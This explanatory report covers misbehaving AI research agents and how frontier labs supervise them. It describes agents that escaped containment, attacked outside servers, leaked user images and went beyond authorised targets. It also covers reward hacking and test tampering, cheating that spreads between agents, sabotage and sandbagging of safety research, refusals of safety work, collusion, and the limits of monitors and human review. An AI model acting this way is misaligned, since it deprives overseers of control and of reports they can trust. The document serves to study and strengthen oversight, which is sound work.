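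TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment on 20 September and that a kill switch had failed. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models that week. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, wrote that the security upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

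The pause also came hours after OpenAI disclosed that agents searching US government websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models*, reports that agents found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. The incidents did not appear to expose non-public information. In a more harmful case, OpenAI's agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users.

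### What the tests reveal about research agents

These incidents are an unreliable guide to how often research agents misbehave, because models in security tests are told to attack something, often with safeguards off. Research agents do other kinds of work and usually run with more protection. OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and software used for ChatGPT.

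Still, research agents can face many of the conditions that led to the attacks. They may encounter a missing file, a broken experiment or a target that no method can reach. They may have a score to improve, share services with hundreds of other agents, and run for days. They also often have legitimate access to the code and clusters that the test models had to break into.

Flaws in training can also affect a model's behaviour in other settings. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of its own RL tasks that it knew models could cheat on. In simulations, the model then broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own scoring. Before this training, the model did not misbehave as much, so the flawed tasks probably caused the difference, at least in simulations.

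A lab that speeds up research can therefore create this problem faster than it can fix it. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing new RL tasks more quickly than it could check them. In February, it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model was learning to game its rewards. In April, it froze changes to its RL tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them.

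The test incidents also damaged research directly by taking a shared service offline, delaying training and putting the results of an evaluation in doubt. If the agents had submitted the flags they had worked out, OpenAI might have credited the prototype with hacking skills it had not shown.

### How common such incidents are

Disclosed incidents, like published success stories, don't by themselves show how often such events happen. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. That rate understates the risk when Claude reaches a real system, because most runs probably never gave it the chance to reach one. In a simulated test based on the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Those rates apply only to a situation designed to tempt the model.

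Incident counts depend just as much on how an incident is defined. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models behaved in ways that evaluators would consider problematic. That total includes failed attempts and tests in which staff tried to provoke misbehaviour, and most of the cases caused no known harm. A rate of 1.5% across a million test runs would produce 15,000 cases. The Hugging Face attack could count as one incident or as 700, and the 700 would not be independent, because the agents were encouraging one another.

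The number of disclosed incidents also depends on how hard companies look. Anthropic found its cases only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search. It later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, which is some evidence that severe cases were rare at Anthropic. But automated filters flagged 9.2 million of those transcripts for review, Claude did the reviewing, and Anthropic's first AI-led search had missed one case. A company that has disclosed no incidents may have safer agents, or may have searched its records less thoroughly.

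## How an AI researcher could corrupt the work it does

The July attacks were discovered because agents knocked out a shared service and broke into another company's servers. A research agent could harm the next model much less visibly, by producing a wrong result that people believe. It might make an honest mistake, raise a score without improving what the score measures, sabotage the work on purpose, or pass its own traits to a model it helps train. Agents already make honest mistakes and raise scores in this way. The evidence for sabotage and inherited traits comes mostly from experiments designed to look for or produce them.

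### Honest mistakes

In *PostTrainBench*, each agent has ten hours and one chip to train a small base model for a single benchmark, and it is not allowed to train on the test questions. One of the benchmarks, which tests whether a model can call software tools correctly, has a public dataset with a section labelled "train" that contains the test questions. GPT-5.1 Codex Max often missed this and trained on them, which spoiled results for three of the four base models. *PostTrainBench* counts this as reward hacking, though a person could easily have made the same mistake. In either case, the high score is weak evidence of how well the trained model calls tools.

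Agents can make such mistakes faster than people can check for them. Suppose a team produces 100 analyses a month, 5 of them wrong. Its reviewers check all 100 and catch 4 of the 5 errors. Agents then raise output to 800 analyses a month, but the reviewers can still check only 100. If the agents are as accurate as people, 40 analyses are wrong and about 36 errors get through, instead of 1. Even if the agents make half as many mistakes per analysis, about 18 get through.

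Copies of one model may also repeat the same mistake, such as trusting a misleading label in a dataset, and their agreement will then look like confirmation. Human researchers who misread the dataset would probably do so in different ways, and their conflicting results would prompt someone to look again.

### Tuning a model to the test

Other *PostTrainBench* agents broke the rules more knowingly. An AI judge that audited a later batch of runs raised 23 flags for training on test material, across five agents. Some agents loaded the test questions and trained on them. In one subtler case, Claude Opus 4.6 looked up which test questions its model had failed and wrote training examples aimed at those failures.

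An invented example shows why this matters. A test has 200 questions, and a model answers 120 correctly. An agent reads the 80 failures, writes several close variants of each, and trains the model on them. Another agent trains the same model on broad practice material. The team then compares the two versions:

| Version | Score on the test | Score on fresh questions |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60% | 60% |
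| Trained on broad practice | 70% | 70% |
| Trained on variants of the failed questions | 90% | 63% |

If the team looks only at the test, it keeps the version that scored 90% and gives up seven points of real ability. Later experiments then start from the worse model.

Studying a model's failures is also ordinary good practice. A researcher who notices that a model keeps getting dates wrong should add training data about dates. Adding data becomes reward hacking when it improves the model's answers to the known questions but not to others of the same kind, and the team needs new questions to tell the difference.

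Agents can also lose track of a rule during a long session. About two and a half hours into one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it was not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's API. After hours of failed training, it used the API for this. The instruction was probably no longer in the model's context.

In *PostTrainBench*, Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most flags for cheating, 12 in 84 runs. The paper suggests from this that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. But Gemini 3.1 Pro came a close second with no violations, so ability alone doesn't explain which agents cheat.

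### Cheating that spreads between agents

Research agents often read and build on one another's work, so one agent's cheat can reach many others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. Agents had instructions not to tamper with the tests or write code tailored to them, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

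In most of the experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether an automatic check had accepted the code. The results below all come from OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, but from different experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
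| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 94% |
| The same label, plus a note that an audit had reversed it | 68% |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

Agents also began cheating without an example to copy. In teams whose record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the agents working alone with that sentence in their instructions, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams with an empty record whose instructions left it out.

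One explanation is that agents treat acceptance as permission. The effect of that single sentence supports this, since the sentence contained no cheat to copy. Another is that agents learn a working method from the record, which would explain why many copied even rejected cheats. Both probably contribute, so a lab that rejects a cheat but leaves it where other agents can read it has probably solved only part of the problem.

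The habit of cheating carried over to new tasks, but mostly within a session. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing on the first. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Copying may not explain the whole gap, because seeing honest neighbours fail the test also made agents more likely to cheat. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

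Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record didn't label the cheat, but 82% cheated if the record showed it as accepted. Timing matters for a lab because its codebase works much like Vaid's record. Code that passes the tests goes in, and later agents read it.

These rates probably overstate how often research agents would cheat, because no honest solution could pass and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

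### From cheating to wider misbehaviour

A model that learns to cheat during training may also start to misbehave in other ways. In a study published in November 2025, Anthropic told models about ways to cheat on coding tasks, through either their instructions or training documents, and then trained them with reinforcement learning on tasks where those cheats worked. Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in unrelated tests, including by sabotaging code for AI safety research.

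Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the study at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. In most set-ups the models learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. In a test that gave the smallest model a chance to frame a colleague, one run misbehaved in 65% of trials and a second run, with a different random seed, in 39%. In another set-up, the largest model's overall misalignment fell after the training. Two models became more misaligned just from reading the documents about cheating, before any RL, which Anthropic had not found.

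Small open models may be a poor guide to how AI research agents could corrupt their work. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, models with 8 and 14 billion parameters were very slow to learn to cheat, if they learned at all, unless researchers prompted them to look for exploits.

The closest test of a frontier model is Anthropic's experiment with 80 flawed RL tasks. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) report in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* that the resulting model misbehaved to score well. When there was no clear grader, it seemed aligned, and they found no research sabotage. A model like this might do sound safety research if that were the easiest way to score well. If a convincing but empty result scored just as well, nothing in its training would favour the sound one.

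### Deliberate sabotage

A misaligned model could have a reason to weaken research meant to detect or change its goals. It could introduce errors or sandbag (deliberately perform below its ability). The evidence on whether models would do this points in a different direction from the evidence on whether people would notice.

The UK AI Security Institute looked for a tendency to sabotage in four models from 2025: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), each model acted as a research assistant inside a simulated AI lab, with tasks that involved monitoring or changing either itself or a different model. An AI grader flagged some possible sabotage, but people reviewed a sample of the flagged cases and found that every case in the sample was a false alarm.

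Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 often refused to help, particularly with research that would reduce models' autonomy. Refusals are easy to see, so they are much less dangerous than sabotage. But if agents turn down safety work more often than other work, automation will speed up safety research less.

Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a model could have passed these tests if it sabotaged research only when it was sure it wouldn't be caught. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36% of cases when it could reason before answering, and the early Opus 4.5 in 17%. Anthropic later published case studies from the summer of 2026 in which frontier models from several developers sabotaged code or falsified labels used to monitor AI. These cases show that models can sabotage such work, but there are too few to show how common this is.

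Anthropic reported in March 2025 that models could sandbag machine-learning experiments undetected by simple AI monitors. In January 2026 it found that its pre-release audits could catch a model it had trained to sabotage the company overtly, but such a model is much easier to catch than one that sandbags.

*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) used a human expert as a stand-in for a future misaligned model. The expert carried out ten safety projects honestly and then produced sabotaged versions. The 25 auditors had 90 minutes per project, AI assistance, and a detailed log of the work. Audits of sabotaged projects had higher suspicion ratings than audits of honest ones in 59% of comparisons. Guessing would give 50%, and the difference could have been chance. Auditors fully identified what was wrong in 17%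 of their opportunities to do so.

Honest research also contains odd choices and loose ends, so the auditors raised many false alarms. If 1% of real projects were sabotaged and auditors performed as they did here, about 1.6% of the projects they flagged would be sabotaged, hardly better than picking at random. The best AI auditors probably did better than people. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked the sabotaged project higher 73% of the time and fully identified 32% of the planted flaws.

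The experiment may exaggerate the problem, because the expert already knew the honest results when planning the sabotage. A real saboteur would often have to guess them. All the sabotage also came from one person, so another saboteur might be easier or harder to catch.

### Traits that pass to a successor

A model can also influence its successor without anyone intending it. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026, first released in 2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a "teacher" model to prefer owls and then had it write only sequences of numbers. They trained a "student", a copy of the original model, on those numbers. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

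Misalignment spread in the same way. Cloud and colleagues made a teacher misaligned by training it on insecure code, had it write numbers, and removed any with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers to about 10% of neutral questions, roughly ten times the rate of the control models. In a more realistic version, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on school mathematics problems, and filters removed wrong answers and any sign of misalignment. About 8% of the student's answers were still misaligned, compared with less than 1% for the controls.

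The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain why. In a simplified version, let Δ be the small change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait, and let *J* describe how the shared starting model's outputs respond to changes in its parameters. On the training prompts, the teacher's outputs differ from the starting model's by about *J*Δ. If the student takes one small step of size η towards those outputs, its parameters change by:

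student's change = η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ

The overlap between this change and the teacher's is η‖*J*Δ‖², which can't be negative. The student therefore moves at least partly in the teacher's direction, whatever the prompts are about, unless Δ had no effect on those outputs. A student from a different base model has a different *J*, so the guarantee doesn't apply. The theorem covers only one small step, so it doesn't establish how strong a trait will be after full training.

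Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. LoRA reduces the computing resources needed for training by adjusting only a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. In their experiments with open models, animal preferences passed to the student only with certain LoRA settings, and the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. The effect also depended on the opening instructions. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when it had the same instructions as in training, but in only 13% without them.

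These results suggest that accidental transmission is less likely in a lab's main training runs. But Nief and colleagues studied preferences, not misalignment, and they could not examine the training service used for the original results on OpenAI's models because the company doesn't publish its details. Nature Asia notes that Cloud and colleagues also consider their animal and tree preferences simplistic, so it is still unclear how more complex traits might spread.

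A successor can also pick up traits without any hidden signal. Suppose an AI grader gives slightly higher marks to confident answers. RL will push the new model towards confidence on every task, even if nobody wanted that and each mark looks reasonable. This can happen even if the grader and the new model have different base models. Agents that write training data could have a similar influence. In an Anthropic experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and might have influenced it in this way.

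### Why safety research is more exposed

All these problems can affect any kind of AI research, but errors are more likely to be caught in work on making models more capable. If an agent wrongly reports that a change improves coding, a larger training run or dissatisfied customers will probably expose the error. A false report that a model no longer deceives people gives the company the test results it hoped for, and the mistake may surface only after the model has caused harm.

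Rare failures are also hard to rule out. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests, evaluators can conclude with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 0.3%, which could still mean 30,000 failures in ten million conversations. Even this limited assurance is weaker if the model can recognise tests, because it may behave differently elsewhere. A model can also pass a test without recognising it if the test lacks the conditions under which the model misbehaves. Anthropic's flawed-task model looked normal in standard alignment tests, and Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits gave no warning of the severe misalignment its models showed in the security-test incidents.

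A misaligned model may gain nothing by making its successor worse at mathematics, but it could gain a lot from a faulty test for hidden goals, because later models with hidden goals would keep passing it.

Safety research isn't always harder to check than capability research. Chen and colleagues point out that public benchmarks already measure many alignment failures, including deception and flattery, though they say it is hard to measure whether automated research really brings aligned AI closer. A benchmark makes progress visible, but agents can also tune a model to it. Some capability research is hard to check too, such as a pretraining method that works only at very large scale. Shenoy and colleagues tested only safety projects, so their experiment can't show how much harder it is to catch sabotage in safety research than in other research.

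### Clumsy failures and hidden ones

A common reply to these worries is that the failures found so far were clumsy. One *PostTrainBench* agent, MiniMax M2.5, wrote in a code comment that it was repeating data to overfit to the test. Another, Kimi K2.5, wrote that its training had failed, so it would submit the developer's finished model instead. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that an AI judge was highly effective at spotting unambiguous reward hacking. Vaid's AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats.

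Newer models may also cheat less. OpenAI built a test based on the Hugging Face attack to see whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond their authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

The reply is convincing for coding tasks with explicit rules, where a reviewer can check the code against the rules, but less convincing for open-ended research. *EvilGenie*'s judge did well on unambiguous cases, which are almost by definition easy to recognise. In the sabotage experiment, at least three auditors examined each project, yet nobody even partly identified 16 of the 33 planted flaws. People can only collect examples of failures they notice, so a list of clumsy failures would look much the same whether or not subtler ones existed.

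Punishing visible failures can make the remaining ones harder to find. Vaid cites a 2025 experiment in which researchers penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. Under heavy training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down the intention.

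## How the labs supervise their agents

OpenAI and Anthropic both use several safeguards in case their agents make mistakes or misbehave. Before an agent starts, the labs limit what it can access. Automated systems then monitor its actions, other AI models and people review its work, and investigators can search the records later. AI does most of this checking because agents take far more actions than people can review.

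### From request to merge

Suppose the agent in the warm-up example has found that the gentler start works better, and the researcher wants to add the agent's change to the shared codebase. The steps below combine what the two companies have described, so neither company necessarily follows all of them in this order.

The agent needs permission to edit the recipe and start small training runs, but not to delete other teams' results or send files outside the company. Labs have loosened such limits as agents have become more useful. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that a year earlier, the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but that such access was routine by May 2026.

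Anthropic divides the risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but wider access increases the damage they could do. If a serious failure becomes half as likely but could do four times the damage, the expected damage doubles. Labs sometimes tighten access again for this reason. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after Claude submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions.

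An automated check can intercept a risky action before the agent takes it. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, OpenAI generally requires employees who use Codex to have Auto-Review, a feature that sends potentially dangerous actions back to the user (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). It would probably let an agent edit the recipe, but it might refer a request to delete a folder that other teams use back to the researcher.

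Checking actions one at a time is not enough for long jobs. OpenAI found this out during limited internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods. The model did unwanted things that the company's tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access to it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve. For instance, reducing the data per step after a crash looks harmless unless the reviewer sees that the agent did not make the same change to the other run.

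OpenAI added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it to alert the user, who then decides whether to continue. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the missed ones to be minor. The replay was a fairly easy test, because OpenAI had studied those failures while building the safeguards. After the replay, the company restored limited access.

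At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads the agent's finished change before it can merge. The reviewer would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents, but engineers had missed those bugs, so it can catch problems that human review doesn't.

That result is weaker evidence about the code agents write now. Anthropic describes the bugs as its engineers' mistakes, so the analysis mostly tested how well Claude reviews human code rather than its own. The analysis also started from bugs that had caused incidents. A flaw in a training recipe that makes the next model slightly worse may never cause an incident, so this kind of analysis would leave it out.

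A person may then approve the change. In this case, the researcher would help most by checking whether the two runs were comparable, which takes longer than reading the edited lines. People who approve things all day tend not to look that closely. *Approval is not oversight* (2026), a blog post from the software vendor Unless, repeats figures that Anthropic published about Claude Code, including some from a trial with 1,053 paid testers. Users approved 97% of permission requests. Human review caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, and an automated check caught 89%.

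The testers missed six out of seven dangerous commands, which is alarming. Their 97% approval rate isn't alarming in itself, since most requests are probably harmless. If the human and automated checks failed independently, adding human approval to the automated check would raise the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89% to about 90.5%. Researchers who review a finished change may do better than testers who approve single commands. Anthropic released the figures while announcing that automatic mode would become the default in Claude Code, so a poor result for people helped Anthropic's case.

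The last check comes after the merge. If later training runs go wrong, an investigator can review what the agent did in its session, provided the company kept an accurate record. OpenAI's training guidelines call for tamper-proof records of agents in training, evaluations and internal deployment. Anthropic found its fourth security-test incident by searching old records months after it happened.

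### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic published a snapshot of this supervision in September 2026. About 30,000 of its agents were running at once. The automated system blocked about one action in 47,000, and people read very few of the cases. About 6% of the company's research compute went to safety.

The low share of blocked actions could mean that agents rarely try anything forbidden, or that the system lets through actions it should stop. A change over time would be just as ambiguous, because blocks can become more common when agents behave worse or when the company makes its rules stricter. To interpret the share, readers would also need an estimate of how many harmful actions the system misses.

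The 6% figure depends on what Anthropic counts as safety. For example, research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. Anthropic dropped METR's planned check of this split. Safety's share of compute can also fall while the amount it receives rises. If total research compute tripled and safety's share fell from 6% to 4%, safety researchers would have twice as much compute as before.

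### How much people can read

If each of the 30,000 agents took one action every 30 seconds, day and night, together they would take 86.4 million actions a day. Even at five seconds each, reading them all would require 15,000 people working eight-hour days.

People therefore have to rely on an automated system to choose what they read. Suppose that a reviewer needs ten minutes to understand a flagged case, and so can handle 48 a day:

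| Share of actions flagged | Cases per day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 47,000 | About 1,840 | 38 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8,640 | 180 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 86,400 | 1,800 |

At Anthropic's rate of blocking, a few dozen full-time reviewers could read every blocked action, and a team of ten could read about a quarter of them. But the actions that the system found only slightly suspicious and let through are more worrying, because it has already stopped the others. Flagging these for human review would soon raise the workload to the levels in the lower rows of the table.

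Most flagged cases would also be false alarms. If 100 of the day's actions were dangerous and the system blocked 89 of them, only about one in 21 blocked actions would be dangerous. A reviewer who has dismissed twenty harmless cases may spend less than ten minutes on the next one.

Reading a random sample avoids depending on the system's choices, but it is a poor way to find rare events. If ten reviewers read 480 random actions and found nothing wrong, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that less than about 0.6% of actions were harmful. At 86.4 million actions a day, more than 500,000 a day could still be harmful.

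The rate of one action every 30 seconds is invented, but Anthropic had the same problem when it searched its old records. Its filters flagged 9.2 million transcripts, and reading them at ten minutes each would have taken about 770 people a year of full-time work.

### Safety cases for training runs

People can have more influence over a few large decisions, such as whether a training run goes ahead, than over millions of small ones. After agents from its security tests broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI began asking for a written argument before each major training run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before the company continues any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Engineers prepare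 them for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI capability can bring behaviour that nobody predicted.

The documentation has to cover how training shapes the model's behaviour and how the company isolates the model and monitors the run. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the review that follows. In a dissenting report, a colleague looks for flaws in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.

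Individual vetoes make it easier to stop a run than a majority vote would. If three reviewers each have a 50% chance of noticing a fatal flaw and judge independently, at least one will notice it 87.5% of the time, while a majority will notice it only half the time. In practice, the reviewers all work for the company that wants the new model, and they all read the same documents, so they are likely to miss some of the same flaws.

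Under the guidelines, OpenAI intends to count safety in the performance reviews of those who lead a run, which gives them some reason to care about the result. According to 卜, internal oversight bodies can also read the safety cases, and auditors are to have enough access to check the claims in them. If someone discovers a problem that undermines a safety case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI is supposed to have a plan ready for pausing every affected run.

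Under OpenAI's guidelines, staff must acknowledge a high-priority alert within a set time, or the run pauses automatically. Agents also search for flawed training tasks and repair them, and people check some of the data. OpenAI was still putting these practices in place when it published the guidelines.

### Isolating and stopping agents

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external release, with different safeguards at each stage. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring. 日本時事新聞 reports that the company does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm at this stage, because the models have not finished their safety training. Research can also involve unusually large groups of agents, such as the 10,000 that OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics.

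OpenAI now trains frontier models in environments without internet access and monitors all of their output. The company said in August that it had used its two-week pause in reinforcement learning partly to extend this monitoring. If a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, the system calls security staff and stops the work automatically.

When OpenAI employees start using a model for ordinary work, it leaves the isolated environment and may have access to the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI considers this a major change in risk. Before this step, staff test the model's alignment and replay records of past Codex sessions to see how the new model behaves. Afterwards, OpenAI continues to monitor everything the model produces, particularly for attempts to send confidential data where it shouldn't go.

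Many of the research agents that write and test code for OpenAI's staff probably belong to this second stage. They need access to the codebase to be useful, so the company can't isolate them as strictly as a model in training. It relies more on the model behaving well and on the systems monitoring it.

If those systems find a problem, someone has to be able to stop the agent quickly. On 20 September, an OpenAI monitor noticed within 15 minutes that an agent in training had got online, and a person began investigating three minutes later. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that it then took more than two hours to end the job. Faster detection would therefore have made little difference.

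OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system that the company has since built to track and stop research work. The system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and OpenAI is trying to shorten that delay. Because the system cuts off the model itself, it works even if a researcher's program has no stop button. Output also halts if Control Room fails.

The 35-second time starts when someone decides to stop the work, while the 2.5-hour delay in September also included the time people needed to work out what was happening. A rule that pauses work after an unanswered alert would not have helped in September, because a person responded within minutes. The automatic stop for internet access is more relevant to that case, since it doesn't wait for anyone to decide.

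If 10,000 agents each issued a command every ten seconds, they would issue 35,000 commands in the 35 seconds before the system stopped them.

### AI that watches AI

Like an AI grader, an AI monitor may miss the same mistakes as the agent it watches if both come from the same family of models. Suppose agents attempt 100 dangerous actions and each of two monitors catches 89 of them. About one action gets past both if the monitors fail independently, but 11 do if they fail on exactly the same actions, as many as would get past one monitor alone.

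The monitor could also side with the agent. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a newsletter article, notes that METR has warned of "collusion" between AI agents. In OpenAI's July incident, agents working together often went along with each other even when they had doubts, although none had the job of supervising the others.

OpenAI combines safeguards that should fail for different reasons. For example, a model that fools a monitor still can't get online if it has no network connection. OpenAI also tests how easy each model is to monitor, for instance by checking whether its reasoning states an intention to cheat. Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators, whose work would include verifying its safety practices and reporting incidents. They are less likely to share the company's assumptions, but like its staff they have limited time, so they will also need AI to choose most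 of what they read.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed making further progress depend on better supervision. As Kaplan describes it, each lab would commit not to cross a given capability limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a particular milestone.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the broadest outside assessment of how well supervision was working. It concluded that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. They could not have kept a large one hidden from an active investigation or protected one from a determined effort to shut it down, but METR expected more robust ones to become substantially more plausible within months. Each company could withhold non-public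 information and could have withdrawn from the assessment without public notice. The assessment predates the July attack and most of the safeguards that OpenAI has added since.

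## Risk thresholds, disclosure and law

Monitors and kill switches deal with one action or one training run at a time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each set their own thresholds for the level of research automation that would call for stronger protection across the whole company. Each company decides when it has crossed its thresholds and can change them.

### Anthropic's two-part test

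Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, covers automated research in any field where sudden progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics or weapons. For now, the company tests only for automated AI research, which is easier to assess and could quickly bring on the other dangers. Anthropic counts the threshold as met in either of two cases:

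1. Its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
2. It observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the earlier rate, and it is plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

The second case requires the new pace to be double both the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest pace it observed over at least three model generations before AI contributed much. The trend must also seem likely to cause even greater acceleration if it continues.

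The first case still looks some way off. In June, METR (2026) judged that Claude Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. An unreleased model known as Model 2 scored 62.8% on Anthropic's CoBench test. The company would expect a full replacement for its research staff to score 85%.

Anthropic illustrates the second case with a hypothetical company whose training compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple every year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two years of progress in one year would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If compute still only triples that year, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient, which is equal to three normal years of algorithmic progress.

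Anthropic treats this doubling as a "potential early warning". Its August 2026 risk report, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes the most acute danger as a gain of between a thousand and ten billion times within a year. With the ninefold baseline from the example, a thousandfold gain is only about 3.1 times the normal pace, and a ten-billionfold gain is about 10.5 times. A doubling of the pace is therefore fairly close to the lower end of the danger range, and a company that confirmed it many months late might have little time left to prepare.

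### What crossing the threshold triggers

Anthropic does not have to stop or slow its research when it meets the threshold. It plans to have these measures in place by then:

- ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers
- an "eyes on everything" system that logs all critical AI development and uses AI to search the logs for threats, including from staff and from AI systems
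- systematic tests of Claude's alignment, including studies of the model's internal workings
- internal testing that finds more ways around Claude's safeguards than all the participants in its public bug-bounty programmes together
- published reports on all of this, with review by at least one outside expert

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research centre, describes a commitment by Anthropic to pursue the goals in its public safety roadmap. Anthropic says that missing those goals would "reflect poorly" on it, so the main penalty is damage to its reputation.

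The policy also contains more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. A developer past the threshold should be able to argue convincingly that even a malicious chief executive could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. It should also show that the models have not acquired dangerous goals, while allowing for the possibility that AI systems tampered with the evidence. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own because, if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

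Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company completed one of the planned measures, the internal testing goal, on 6 October, almost three months early. It did so after comparing an automated system with its bug-bounty programmes for biological-weapons safeguards. This work helps stop outsiders from misusing Claude but has little to do with research agents.

The "eyes on everything" system matters much more for them. According to the August report, one of Anthropic's monitors read the output of most internal sessions in which the model reasoned at length. A stronger monitor, which could also see the instructions, covered only a quarter of the potentially impactful actions from the most common coding agents. Researchers then read about 50 cases a week. The report also acknowledged that an AI system with enough knowledge of its situation could in principle predict some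 of the gaps in monitoring.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed it

METR objected to more in Anthropic's February report than the staff survey and the neglect of acceleration short of full automation. METR said that without later evidence about the model, it would probably have rejected the report's conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. Anthropic then prepared a revision, but METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

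The public version of the August report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate of just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

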